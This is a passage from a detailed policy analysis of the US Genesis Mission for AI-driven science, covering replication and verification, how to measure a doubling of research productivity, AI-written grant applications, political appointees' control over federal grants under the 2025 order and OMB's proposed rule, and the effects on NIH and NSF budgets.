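Kratsios expects this problem to grow. AI makes it easy to produce a plausible result, but checking one is still slow, and he calls building a system that can keep up "the central challenge". Existing research already contains many errors that AI can pick up. He cites projects in which between half and two-thirds of psychology studies, and over a third of prominent economics experiments, failed when other researchers repeated them.

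Kratsios's proposed remedy draws on *The Replication Engine*, a 2025 plan by Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli for the Institute for Progress. AI agents would read a new paper, reconstruct its software, rerun its analysis and compare the results with the published ones. Kratsios wants common standards so that journals and grant agencies can integrate such a system. He also wants prizes for scientists who replicate or disprove influential papers.

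This would catch a paper whose numbers do not follow from its data, but it would miss a badly run experiment, because the agents would analyze the same bad data. Researchers discovered the psychology failures by running the experiments again with new participants. Rerunning the original calculations would have exposed few of them.

Mathematics is easier, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step of an argument. Kratsios describes a project to translate the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, into a form that such a program can check. More than twenty people worked on it for 18 months and got stuck. In September 2025 a startup finished it with AI in three weeks.

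Kratsios and Vought say little about automated checking in the memo, though it is central to the report. They list four funding priorities for AI in science (AI as an instrument of discovery, foundation models, data, and links with laboratory equipment), and none is about verifying results. NIH has a separate program for replication studies, but an agency that followed the memo's AI priorities closely could still produce many more findings without getting better at checking them.

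### Speculation about a market of AI agents

Toward the end of his report, Kratsios imagines AI agents buying and selling research. A funder offers $1 million for the first validated drug target for a rare disease. An agent notices a promising lead and offers a smaller bounty to anyone who can replicate it. Other agents bid for the work, and the winner hires an automated laboratory over the internet. The laboratory returns digitally signed results, and software releases the money once the agents have verified each step. Human experts step in when the evidence is ambiguous, and a permanent shared record shows who contributed what.

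Kratsios presents this as speculation. He writes that "none of this exists today in a mature form", and the memo does not ask agencies to build it. Some parts do exist, including robotic laboratories and online groups that pool money for research.

Verification is again the weak point. A digital signature can show which laboratory sent a result and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the laboratory used the right cells. Agents paid for meeting the terms of a contract would also have an incentive to meet them as cheaply as possible, whether or not that helped patients. Bounties, like prizes, would probably work best where success is easy to define.

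### How to measure a doubling

Genesis's central promise is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. Gil applies the goal to the country's entire "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Companies pay for most of that R&D, so the government could run Genesis perfectly and still miss the target if productivity in corporate laboratories grows too slowly.

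Gil did not offer a single measure of productivity. Among the outcomes he mentioned, he stressed AI models that can handle advanced scientific work, and he said he wanted to solve problems "faster and more impactfully than before". A new model is a tool, so counting it as a success would measure the equipment scientists have rather than the results they produce.

Whether Genesis succeeds could depend on the measure of research productivity. Papers per research dollar would be easy to double, since AI can help write papers, and patents have a similar weakness. Bloom and colleagues' measure, growth divided by research effort, is harder to inflate. If today's research effort produces 1 percent growth a year, doubling productivity would raise growth to 2 percent with the same effort, but only to 1.6 percent (2 × 0.8) if effort fell by a fifth.

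The past decline in research productivity makes the goal harder to reach. If productivity in computer chip research keeps falling at the rate Bloom found, it will roughly halve in ten years. For it to double instead, AI would have to make chip research about four times as productive as it would otherwise be by then.

Even if productivity doubled, the government would need a comparison to know whether Genesis was responsible, because scientists outside the program are adopting AI too. The Energy Department is unusually well placed to make one. It turned down more than 4,700 applications in July, and some of those teams must have narrowly missed an award. It could offer a random half of these near misses access to the Genesis platform and record how long each team in both halves took to answer its original question. The executive order already requires the energy secretary to report every year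 on what the program has achieved, starting in November 2026, and those reports could include the results.

### Why a doubling is plausible

AI research tools improved so quickly in 2026 that parts of Kratsios's July report already seem cautious. He wrote that AI systems had "begun to prove novel theorems". On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settled two other central conjectures in the same area. AI sped up the checking as well as the discovery, and by the next day the proof was in a form that a proof assistant could check. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

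General-purpose AI models have made progress in laboratory science, including protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models could design new proteins with reasoning and code, work that usually requires specialized biology software. Specialized models still helped with some steps. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their intended targets, according to UA.News, so a laboratory would have to make and test roughly nine proteins to find one that did. That could be a very good rate for a drug developer, but the designs still need laboratory testing.

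*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, a skill many scientists regard as a matter of taste and experience. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so the test isolated skill in deciding what to try and what to conclude. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the efficiency of AI models on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

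The experiments in these tasks were fast and cheap and ran entirely on computers, so the result may not carry over to a biology laboratory. If it did, scientists could reach the same answer with fewer experiments, so AI would save physical work as well as thinking time.

None of these three results depended on Genesis. They make it more likely that American science will speed up, but they also suggest that much of the gain could come without a federal program. The best argument for Genesis is that it could extend these tools to fields where companies see little profit, by paying for data and equipment that nobody else would provide.

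### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Kratsios himself names three limits on AI. The first is feedback, since physicists have many theories about the universe but lack the observations to choose among them. The second is physical work, because cells take time to divide and engineers take time to build a rocket. The third is institutions, including journals, funding agencies and the rules for clinical trials.

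A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI can speed up a share s of a project by a factor of k, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a ten-month project takes four months of planning, coding, analysis and writing, and six months of growing cells. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 months, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Even if the first part took no time, the speedup would be less than 1.7 times. To double the pace, the part that AI speeds up tenfold must take about 56 percent of the original project time.

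If AI also reduced the number of experiments through better choices, and this cut the six months by the factor of 2.3 from *TasteVal*, the whole project would take about three months, more than three times as fast. Whether Genesis can double productivity in laboratory science therefore depends less on faster writing and analysis than on better experiments and automated equipment. The memo's priorities fit this reasonably well, since they include robotics and laboratory data.

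A doubling looks realistic in mathematics and much of computing, where AI can do most of the work and check it quickly. In medicine, new treatments still have to go through trials that follow patients for years, so choosing drugs better would help mainly by reducing the number of trials that fail.

### More papers and fewer topics

The main argument for caution also begins with institutions, the third of Kratsios's limits. He cites *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who distinguish producing papers from making progress in understanding. The production of papers has grown enormously for decades without a matching rise in progress, so they doubt that a lack of papers is holding science back. They compare adding AI to widening a highway when the delay comes from a tollbooth, which lets more cars reach the booth but no more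 get through.

They also worry that AI can improve predictions without improving explanations. Astronomers who believed that the sun circled the earth kept their predictions accurate by adding circles to their theory. A powerful prediction tool might have let them keep that theory even longer.

Errors are also part of their case. Their paper *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) presents evidence that researchers in 294 papers across 17 fields tested models on data that overlapped with, or gave away, what the models were supposed to predict. This made the models look more accurate than they were. Better AI tools might now catch such mistakes, but the tools also let more people build models in fields where few reviewers know what to look for.

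Kratsios accepts much of this argument. He compares AI to the suppression of small forest fires, which looked like a success each time but left fuel for much larger fires later. He wants to reform institutions while expanding AI, but so far the AI expansion has moved faster. By October the Energy Department had selected 297 Genesis projects, while NSF had not yet advertised for a head of its Office of Metascience.

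The best large study so far of AI's effect on science supports both sides. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

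The career benefits are probably smaller than they look, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is modest, and most of the papers predate today's AI agents, which can work on problems that lack large datasets. Still, the study gives individual scientists a strong reason to use AI, even if science as a whole loses some variety.

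Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward subjects with plenty of data. Genesis could add to that pull, because Kratsios looks for problems with large datasets and clear measures of success. Agencies could counter it by spending the memo's data money on fields that have little data now. If they instead improve the datasets that AI researchers already use, the popular topics will become even more popular.

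The growth in papers is already straining the systems that handle them. Kratsios notes that submissions to a leading AI conference rose by 60 percent in one year, and that researchers now must answer low-quality reviews written by AI. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's managers call the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. Most scientists probably post fewer than two papers a month, so the limit affects only the heaviest users.

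These figures do not show that AI has slowed discovery. Some of the extra papers must be useful, and the local smoothing proof is worth more than thousands of papers that add little. But the number of papers would be a poor measure of Genesis's success, because it had already doubled.

### Grant applications written by AI

AI can also flood funding agencies with applications. Suppose 1,000 scientists each send an agency two applications, and it can fund 200 of the 2,000, or one in ten. If AI lets every scientist send four, reviewers have twice as much to read, but the agency still funds only 200, or one in 20. Each scientist has a reason to send four anyway, because anyone who sends only two is less likely to be funded.

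NIH has tried to prevent this. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the agency said it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead scientist. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written. The limit is easy to enforce, but the rule on AI writing is much harder to enforce because detection software makes mistakes and scientists can edit the text.

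AI may also make applications more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined confidential proposals from two large universities and public records of NIH and NSF awards. The researchers estimated from the wording how much each applicant had relied on AI. Proposals with more signs of AI were more similar to work the same agency had recently funded. At NIH, they were also more likely to be funded, and the resulting grants produced more papers, though not more of the most highly cited ones. The researchers found no such advantage at NSF.

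The study cannot show that AI caused the similarity, since applicants with conventional ideas may be more willing to let AI write for them. But if AI does steer applicants toward what panels have liked before, it will work against Kratsios's aim of finding unusual ideas, and panels could make more cautious choices even if reviewers' views stay the same.

Fast grants are especially vulnerable to large numbers of AI-written applications. An application of a few pages saves a scientist weeks of work, but an AI agent could write dozens in an afternoon. Long applications were wasteful, though the effort they took discouraged people from submitting ideas they didn't believe in. An agency that shortens its forms will probably need to limit how many applications each scientist can submit, as NIH does, or hold short interviews in which applicants explain their ideas themselves.

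### AI in grant review

Agencies have been stricter about reviewers' use of AI. In 2023 NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques, because sending an application to an outside service would breach confidentiality. The same year, NSF told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved, but it only encouraged applicants to state how they had used AI.

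An agency could solve the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own computers, but it would be harder to establish whether the model's judgments are any good. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tested a limited role for AI in choosing which biomedical research to fund. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes models that learned from earlier competitions and flagged proposals unlikely to succeed. Human experts checked the flagged proposals before the foundation rejected any. This saves reviewers' time, but a model that learns from past decisions will also learn the prejudices in them, so an idea that panels have always disliked may never reach a panel.

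Another approach leaves the decision with people and uses AI to improve their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at the AI conference whose scores Wang used to test golden tickets. An AI system read some 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as where a criticism was vague. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The trial concerned finished papers, but NIH or NSF could try this with grant critiques at little risk, since applicants would at worst receive the reviews they get now.

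A test of whether AI can pick good projects would have to use new applications. If an agency asked a model to pick out the old applications that led to important work, the model would probably do very well, because its training data may include the resulting papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found this same mistake in 294 papers. With new applications, the agency would have to record the model's scores without showing them to the panel, then wait for the results. It would also have to fund some proposals that the model scored highly and the panel rejected, to learn which of the two had been right.

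## Who decides: scientific judgement and political control

Golden tickets and the ARPA model both move funding decisions from a group to one person. This gives scientists more power if that person is free to act on her own scientific judgment, but it gives officials more power if someone above her can overrule her or dismiss her for her choice.

An NSF program officer's job security can affect which studies she funds, even when the funding method stays the same. Suppose a panel ranks a vaccine study 40th out of 100 proposals, but she wants to fund it because she thinks the reviewers missed its importance. She can do so if she has a secure three-year post, but she may well leave the study unfunded if a political appointee who wants less vaccine research will soon decide whether to renew her contract.

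Kratsios and Vought ask agencies in their memo to recruit program officers for limited terms. They don't say who would renew or dismiss those officers, or who would choose the reviewers with golden tickets. But an executive order that President Trump signed a year earlier gives political appointees a role in every discretionary grant (one where the agency chooses the recipient).

### The August 2025 order

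Trump signed the order on 7 August 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). It requires each agency head to name a "senior appointee" to oversee grants. The appointee can be someone the president appointed, a political member of the government's senior management, or a high-ranking employee in another post reserved for political staff.

Before an agency makes an award, the appointee or a designee must discuss the applications with the review panel or the program office. They check that each award is consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. The order doesn't restrict who the designee can be, so an agency could choose a career scientist or a campaign aide.

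Agencies may keep using peer review as long as it remains advisory. This requirement alone changes little, because NSF's panels were already advisory and NIH's institutes already made the final decision. The larger change is that appointees must use their own judgment and may not "routinely defer" to reviewers. It used to be normal for an official to follow the panel's ranking nearly every time, but an appointee who does so now is disobeying the president.

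The order requires only one subject expert to review a research grant, and that expert can be the program officer. NIH must still use the two levels of review that Congress requires, so an appointee there can block a highly rated application but can't simply fund a favorite that skipped review. NSF has no advisory council to block its appointees' choices, so they may have more power.

Many reformers would welcome some of the standards that appointees must apply. Appointees should spread money beyond "a select group of repeat players", fund some work with long-term potential, and value rigor over a university's prestige. But awards must also, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and they may not promote "anti-American values", a phrase the order does not define.

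Appointees will probably have little time to judge the science. If an agency makes 10,000 awards a year and an appointee spends ten minutes on each, the work takes 1,667 hours, or about 42 40-hour weeks. An appointee with other duties would have to rely on staff summaries or keyword searches, which can find a politically sensitive topic much more easily than a weak experiment.

Appointees must also review existing awards every year, with "an accountability mechanism" for the officials who selected them. Such reviews could expose careless program officers, but they could also discourage the bold choices Kratsios wants, because an officer who backs an unpopular project may later have to defend it to a political superior.

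Trump also told agencies to make grants subject to termination "for convenience", which means an agency can end a grant even if the scientist has done nothing wrong. Agencies must put this condition in new grants and, as far as the law allows, add it to existing ones.

### The courts and cancelled grants

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that NIH had illegally ended grants in the administration's first wave of cancellations. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants* (Vergano, 2026) reports that people saw the August order as a reaction to such rulings.

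Two weeks after the order, the Supreme Court made it harder for scientists to recover their grant money. In National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association, it allowed NIH to keep the grants cancelled while the case continued, because disputes over grant payments probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims instead. But it left in place the ruling against the guidance that had led to the cancellations. A scientist might therefore need one court to strike down a policy and another to award the money lost under it.

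These cases concerned cancellations under the older rules. A clause allowing termination for convenience would give the government a stronger defense, because the scientist would have accepted that condition along with the grant.

### The rule proposed in May 2026

An executive order binds agencies, but the next president can revoke it more easily than a regulation. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), proposed on 29 May 2026, would turn government-wide guidance on grants into binding rules. Senior appointees would have to review proposals before funding, and peer review would stay advisory. An agency could also run a competition and then make no award.

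The proposed changes would let an agency end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026). The agency would have to give only a brief summary of its reasons, and it could use the same reasons for a whole class of grants. It would not have to offer a hearing or an appeal unless it accused the recipient of breaking the rules. It could also suspend work for up to 90 days without explaining why.

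If a biologist in the second year of a five-year grant received a one-paragraph letter ending it, identical to letters sent to 300 other laboratories, the proposed rule would not let her demand a hearing at the agency. She could still sue, but Akin Gump thinks OMB designed these provisions to help the government win such cases. The rule also encourages agencies to give multiyear grants longer budget periods, but these provide much less stability if an official can end the grant at will.

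Another provision could discourage risky research by letting agencies treat applicants as a greater risk if they have published studies that other scientists could not replicate. This makes sense for fraud or repeated carelessness. But honest experiments sometimes fail to replicate too, especially in new fields, so scientists might avoid surprising findings to protect their chances of later grants.

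OMB also wants to clarify that agencies may select recipients without competition where the law allows. This could help agencies award grants quickly in an emergency. But an official could also use it to reward an ally, and there would be no rejected applications with better scores to compare with the ally's.

By July, OMB had received almost half a million responses, and opponents were threatening to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Organized campaigns can generate many similar comments, so the total is a poor measure of how many scientists object. Their substance matters more, because a court can strike down a regulation if the government ignores serious objections. Akin Gump also questions whether OMB's legal power over financial management covers everything in the proposal. No court can settle that until OMB issues a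 final rule.

### Congress blocks the rule until 11 December

OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October, but Congress stopped it with a clause in a temporary spending law. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Trump signed it on 2 September. The margins show that the clause was acceptable to both parties, but because the same law kept the government open, they do not show how many members would have voted for the clause alone.

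The clause prevents OMB from issuing this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December. It doesn't cancel the August 2025 order, and it may not stop agencies from acting on their own. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), a scientific association campaigning against the rule, writes in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some agencies are adopting parts of the rule as their own policy. After reading thousands of comments, NSF instead removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

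As of 5 December, the block was due to expire in less than a week. None of the proposed funding bills would extend it, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, another campaign page. If Congress passes one of those bills unchanged, OMB will be free to finish the rule.

### The abandoned order on NIH

In September, the White House considered going further at NIH. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to bring US health-research funding under his control* (2026) reports that Trump told Vought to draft an order creating a board to decide which NIH grants to fund. *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a New York Times report describing an external committee that could veto awards at odds with the president's political agenda. The White House never released a text, so it is unclear whether the committee would have chosen grants or only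 blocked them.

According to Mogensen (2026), in *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH*, the committee would reportedly have included Vought, the government's budget director, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director. Both are political appointees, but Bhattacharya runs the agency and answers for its research. Under the plan, he would have been only one member of the committee.

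Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to the order in a letter on 22 September. She wanted NIH to choose research for its scientific merit and told the administration to send Congress a bill if it wanted more reforms. The next day, a person familiar with the matter said the White House had dropped the order, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reports that the idea could return in a new form.

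| Measure | Who signs off on awards | Role of panel scores | Grounds for ending a grant | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 order | A senior appointee or designee reviews them | Advisory, and appointees may not routinely defer to them | Convenience, including a change in agency priorities | In force |
| OMB rule | Senior appointees review them | Advisory | The agency's interest, with a brief explanation | Proposed; blocked through 11 December |
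| Draft NIH order | A committee with a veto, by most accounts | Unknown | Unknown | Dropped before signing |

### The argument from accountability

The administration's case begins with taxpayers funding the research. Trump writes in the 2025 order that the government holds tax revenue "in trust for the American people". Voters cannot remove a study section the way they can remove a president whose agencies waste money. Its members serve part time, often hold federal grants themselves, and return to their universities after the meeting. On this view, if they repeatedly fund work that the public considers worthless, someone with democratic authority should be able to stop it.

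The White House also says the order adds scrutiny, promising "more rigorous evaluation by political appointees and subject matter experts" in a fact sheet quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump signs order to boost federal oversight of grantmaking*. OMB says that it has helped every modern president bring his priorities into grantmaking, and that its guidance on grants dates to 1958.

This is a good argument for political control over goals. Scientists have no special authority to decide whether the country should spend more on cancer or on quantum computing, and elected officials have always made such choices. Kratsios makes the same distinction, leaving the research itself to scientists.

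OMB's main example of waste at NSF doesn't clearly support reviewing individual awards. OMB cites a 2024 Senate committee report, which found that the share of new NSF grants promoting diversity programs or "far-left perspectives" rose from 0.29 percent in 2021 to 27 percent in 2024. Those figures depend on a broad and disputed category. Even if they are right, OMB blames the increase on funding programs that the previous administration designed to serve its own agenda, so peer reviewers who scored proposals against those programs' criteria were following political priorities.

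A new administration can fix that by changing the programs. Officials could reply that agency staff might ignore the new priorities unless an appointee checks each award. That concern is fair, but checking a sample of awards afterward would address much of it. A veto over every grant goes further, and the next president could use it against research that this administration supports.

Congress is also elected. It created NIH's review system, pays for the grants and voted to delay OMB's rule. AIBS argues that the rule would shift control over how agencies spend that money from Congress to the executive branch. A program officer who follows the law Congress passed is therefore already accountable to voters, though less directly than one who follows the president's appointee.

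### How free scientists would remain

OMB's proposal would also limit how scientists do research. Vergano reports that a grant could pay for attending a conference, even one announced after the grant began, only if the agency had expressly approved it and written it into the grant. Agencies would decide case by case whether to allow international collaboration. Recipients would have to justify each payment request in writing, which would add to the paperwork that Kratsios wants to reduce.

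David Miller, a physicist at the University of Chicago, objected because of his experience with the search for the Higgs boson, the particle that confirmed how other particles get their mass. Song (2026) writes in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* that the United States supplied a quarter of the workforce for that project, which included scientists from rival countries. Miller worries that because such experiments take decades to build, foreign partners may stop relying on a country whose officials can withdraw at any time. An agency could still approve such a project under the rule, but could not easily promise to keep supporting it.

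The proposal also bars federal funding for "disparate-impact studies", which examine whether a policy affects some groups more than others. Akin Gump asks whether this would cover research on why a disease is more common in one race or sex. If it did, the government would be deciding which questions medical researchers could study with federal money, and Kratsios's distinction between public priorities and scientific freedom would mean little for them.

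### Outside review and favoritism

Opponents reply that outside review exists to keep officials from playing favorites. Arthur Caplan, a New York University ethicist who has served on NIH advisory committees, told Mogensen that he doesn't think NIH peer review is broken and asked what a new board would fix "unless it's imposing a political agenda".

Caplan's defense is too generous to the panels, because their reviewers often disagree. But inaccurate reviewers can still protect against favoritism. If 20 scientists from different universities make mostly random mistakes, those mistakes will not consistently help the president's allies. An appointee who makes fewer mistakes could damage trust in the system more if those mistakes all favored one side.

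Peer reviewers can also be biased, since they may go easy on friends or on people who share their theories. NIH's conflict-of-interest rules cover the obvious cases but not a shared preference for a popular theory. A program manager from outside the field could correct that bias, which is a good reason to give managers more discretion but a weaker reason to give the final say to an appointee whose job depends on the president.

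In a statement quoted by Vergano, Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that OMB's rule could give politically connected industries "a functional veto" over research into the risks of their products. If this prediction is right, the favoritism would be hard to detect, because a company could benefit without winning a grant itself. To stop a study of its pesticide, it would only have to persuade one appointee that the study was not in the national interest.

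### Protections for people with discretion

At ARPA agencies, one person can have wide discretion without sole control. A DARPA program manager must persuade the agency's leaders to approve a program before it gets money. The agency then publishes the technical goals and the criteria for choosing proposals, and experts evaluate proposals against them. Managers usually serve for three to five years, so nobody controls a field for decades. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances.

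None of this would protect a manager whose director wanted to please the White House. DARPA's best protection may be that its goals are easier to test than NSF's. If an official forced DARPA to fund a friend's bad radar design, the radar would eventually fail in trials. An NSF official could fund weak mathematics for years before anyone could show it was a poor choice.

The memo's conditions on legal authority and conflicts of interest offer some protection. The legal condition matters most at NIH, where it keeps the panels and councils in place. The conflict-of-interest policies should stop an appointee from funding a company he owns shares in, but they probably wouldn't stop him from blocking a university's funding because the president is angry with it.

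One useful addition in OMB's proposed rule would require recipients to disclose any employee who had worked for the funding agency in the previous two years and who helped with the application or would work on the grant. If an agency hires more managers from industry and universities for short terms, the disclosures would help it notice when one of them leaves to join a grantee.

Agencies could protect discretion from political pressure in a similar way. They could give program managers fixed terms and dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance. They could choose golden ticket holders by lot from a list of qualified scientists before any applications arrive. Above all, they could require anyone who overrules a program manager to give signed, written reasons. Trump's order does not forbid any of these steps, but an agency could not use them to avoid the appointee's review.

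It is less clear how the order affects X-Labs, which NSF funds through other transaction agreements. The order covers grants, cooperative agreements and "similar" awards. If NSF decided that it did not cover X-Labs, the labs' managers would have more independence from appointees than ordinary program officers have, but the public would have fewer rules to hold them to.

### How to tell scientific from political discretion

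Officials can use discretion well and still favor certain subjects. If NSF announces a program in quantum computing and then funds quantum research, it is following a priority that every applicant could see. A decision looks more suspicious when an official rejects a proposal that meets the published criteria and gives a reason those criteria didn't include.

The pattern of overruled scores would help distinguish scientific judgement from political control. A program officer looking for unusual ideas should mostly overrule scores to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, as ARPA-E's directors tended to do. Officials screening proposals for political reasons would mostly reject ones that reviewers agreed were good, and those proposals would share a topic or an institution rather than a scientific weakness.

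Researchers could also compare how often agencies fund applications with equal scores. Suppose universities in open conflict with the White House submit 200 highly rated applications, and other universities submit 200 with the same scores in the same fields. If an agency funds 110 of the first group (55 percent) and 160 of the second (80 percent), the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it could have an innocent explanation, because Trump's order tells agencies to prefer institutions with lower indirect costs when all else is equal, and universities in conflict with the White House might have higher ones. Researchers would have to compare universities with similar indirect cost rates before concluding that the agency was punishing anyone.

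The pattern of grant cancellations can also indicate whether the decisions were scientific. Scientific reasons for ending a project, such as a failed experiment or a missed milestone, differ from one laboratory to the next. If an agency sends hundreds of grantees the same explanation on the same day, or cancels a university's grants soon after a public dispute with it, the reasons are probably not scientific.

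Most of these tests need data that agencies don't routinely publish. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to build systems that link applications, reviewers' scores and later results. Adding the appointee's decision to each record would cost almost nothing and would let independent researchers see when and why an appointee overruled the scientists. NIH especially needs such records. When its institutes published paylines, an applicant who scored inside the cutoff but got no grant could tell that something unusual had happened. Now that NIH has dropped paylines, a political rejection can look the same as an ordinary one.

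Even complete records would not show which scientists avoid a subject because they expect an appointee to reject it. An agency could look for this by comparing the change in applications on sensitive topics after August 2025 with the change in related fields. For example, if proposals on vaccine hesitancy fell sharply while those for other vaccine research held steady, that would suggest the order was discouraging scientists from applying.

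## What it means for budgets, award numbers and universities

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, more than twice what the president had requested. NSF then withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Scientists can therefore lose money even when Congress rejects the president's cuts. They can also lose grants when an agency spends its whole budget. NIH did so in 2025, but it paid for more of its new grants several years in advance, which left less money for other grants.

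### What the president asked for and what Congress gave

The table compares the president's 2026 requests with what Congress enacted, in billions of dollars.

| Agency | President's request for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 27.5 | 48.7 |
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.4 |

For 2027, the president again proposed cutting NSF's budget, this time by 55 percent to $3.96 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. NSF would have concentrated the remaining money on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, and closed its directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion for NSF and the Senate committee $8.83 billion. If they settled on the midpoint, NSF would get about $7.9 billion, a cut of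 nearly 10 percent.

The Senate committee also proposes $500 million more for NIH, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its own NIH funding bill in June on a party-line vote, which makes passage by the full House uncertain. Stand Up for Science Foundation finds that the Senate bills keep funding for most other civilian research close to 2026 levels. The foundation campaigns against the administration's cuts, but Congress's treatment of the 2026 requests supports its view that lawmakers do not want the cuts.

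None of the 2027 figures is final, and the temporary law that funds the agencies expires on 11 December. The memo is mainly about 2028, which has no public figures yet because the president's request is not due until early 2027.

### How much money agencies could move

An agency that wants to change what it funds can most easily redirect money it has not yet promised to anyone. In 2025, NIH spent $26.5 billion on research project grants, its main type of award, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). Most of that went to projects already under way, but NIH also made 8,161 new or renewed grants. The average payment across all its project grants was about $675,000. If these 8,161 grants cost the average, they took up about $5.5 billion, or a fifth of the total. That is a rough estimate of what NIH could redirect within a year without cancelling existing grants.

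NSF has already put $1 billion into a central account that its core programs could not use, according to Wen (2026), *US NSF Issues Fewest New Grants in 40 Years*, a Chinese-language summary of a report in Nature. An NSF employee who asked not to be named said that most of the money was for Grand Research Challenges, the new series of competitions in fields such as advanced materials and AI. By late September, NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants, according to Quinn (2026), *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, and the final figure was higher.

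Science may not lose the $1.4 billion that NSF withheld, because NSF can usually spend its research funds over two years. But the money will probably go to different people for different work. For example, a sociologist whose program ran out of money in August cannot replace it by entering a materials competition the next spring. The $1.4 billion is the closest known match to the "billions" in the July headlines, and NSF set much of it aside before the White House report or within weeks of it.

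### Paying for a whole grant at once

In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, former NIH institute director Jeremy Berg writes that the two most important numbers for researchers are perhaps the size of NIH's budget and the success rate, the share of applications that win funding. Upfront funding can lower the success rate even if the budget stays the same.

An agency with a budget of $100 million a year could make 100 new five-year grants annually and pay each one $200,000 a year. It would then have 500 grants running at any time, and would spend $80 million a year on the 400 older ones and $20 million on the 100 new ones.

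If the agency now pays each new grant's full $1 million at the start, it still owes $80 million on the old grants in the first year, so it can afford only 20 new ones. As the old grants end, it can gradually fund more new ones.

| Year | Owed on old grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $80 million | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | $80 million | 20 | 420 |
| 2 | $60 million | 40 | 360 |
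| 3 | $40 million | 60 | 320 |
| 4 | $20 million | 80 | 300 |
| 5 | $0 | 100 | 300 |
| 9 | $0 | 100 | 500 |

If 1,000 scientists apply each year, the success rate drops from 10 percent to 2 percent in the first year and returns to 10 percent by the fifth. The number of active projects falls 40 percent, from 500 to 300, and doesn't recover until the ninth year, because the small groups of grants from the early years have to end first.

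Over the first four years, the agency makes 200 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, and it never makes up the shortfall. The $200 million for those grants instead becomes a permanent balance of money that the agency has committed but laboratories have not yet spent. The shortfall could force a scientist who applies in year one to close a laboratory.

Upfront funding gives scientists with long grants the security that Kratsios and Vought want for them, and it leaves the agency with fewer bills later. If Congress halved the example agency's budget in year six, the agency could still make 50 new grants without cutting any existing ones. Under the old system, it would owe $80 million and have only $50 million to spend.

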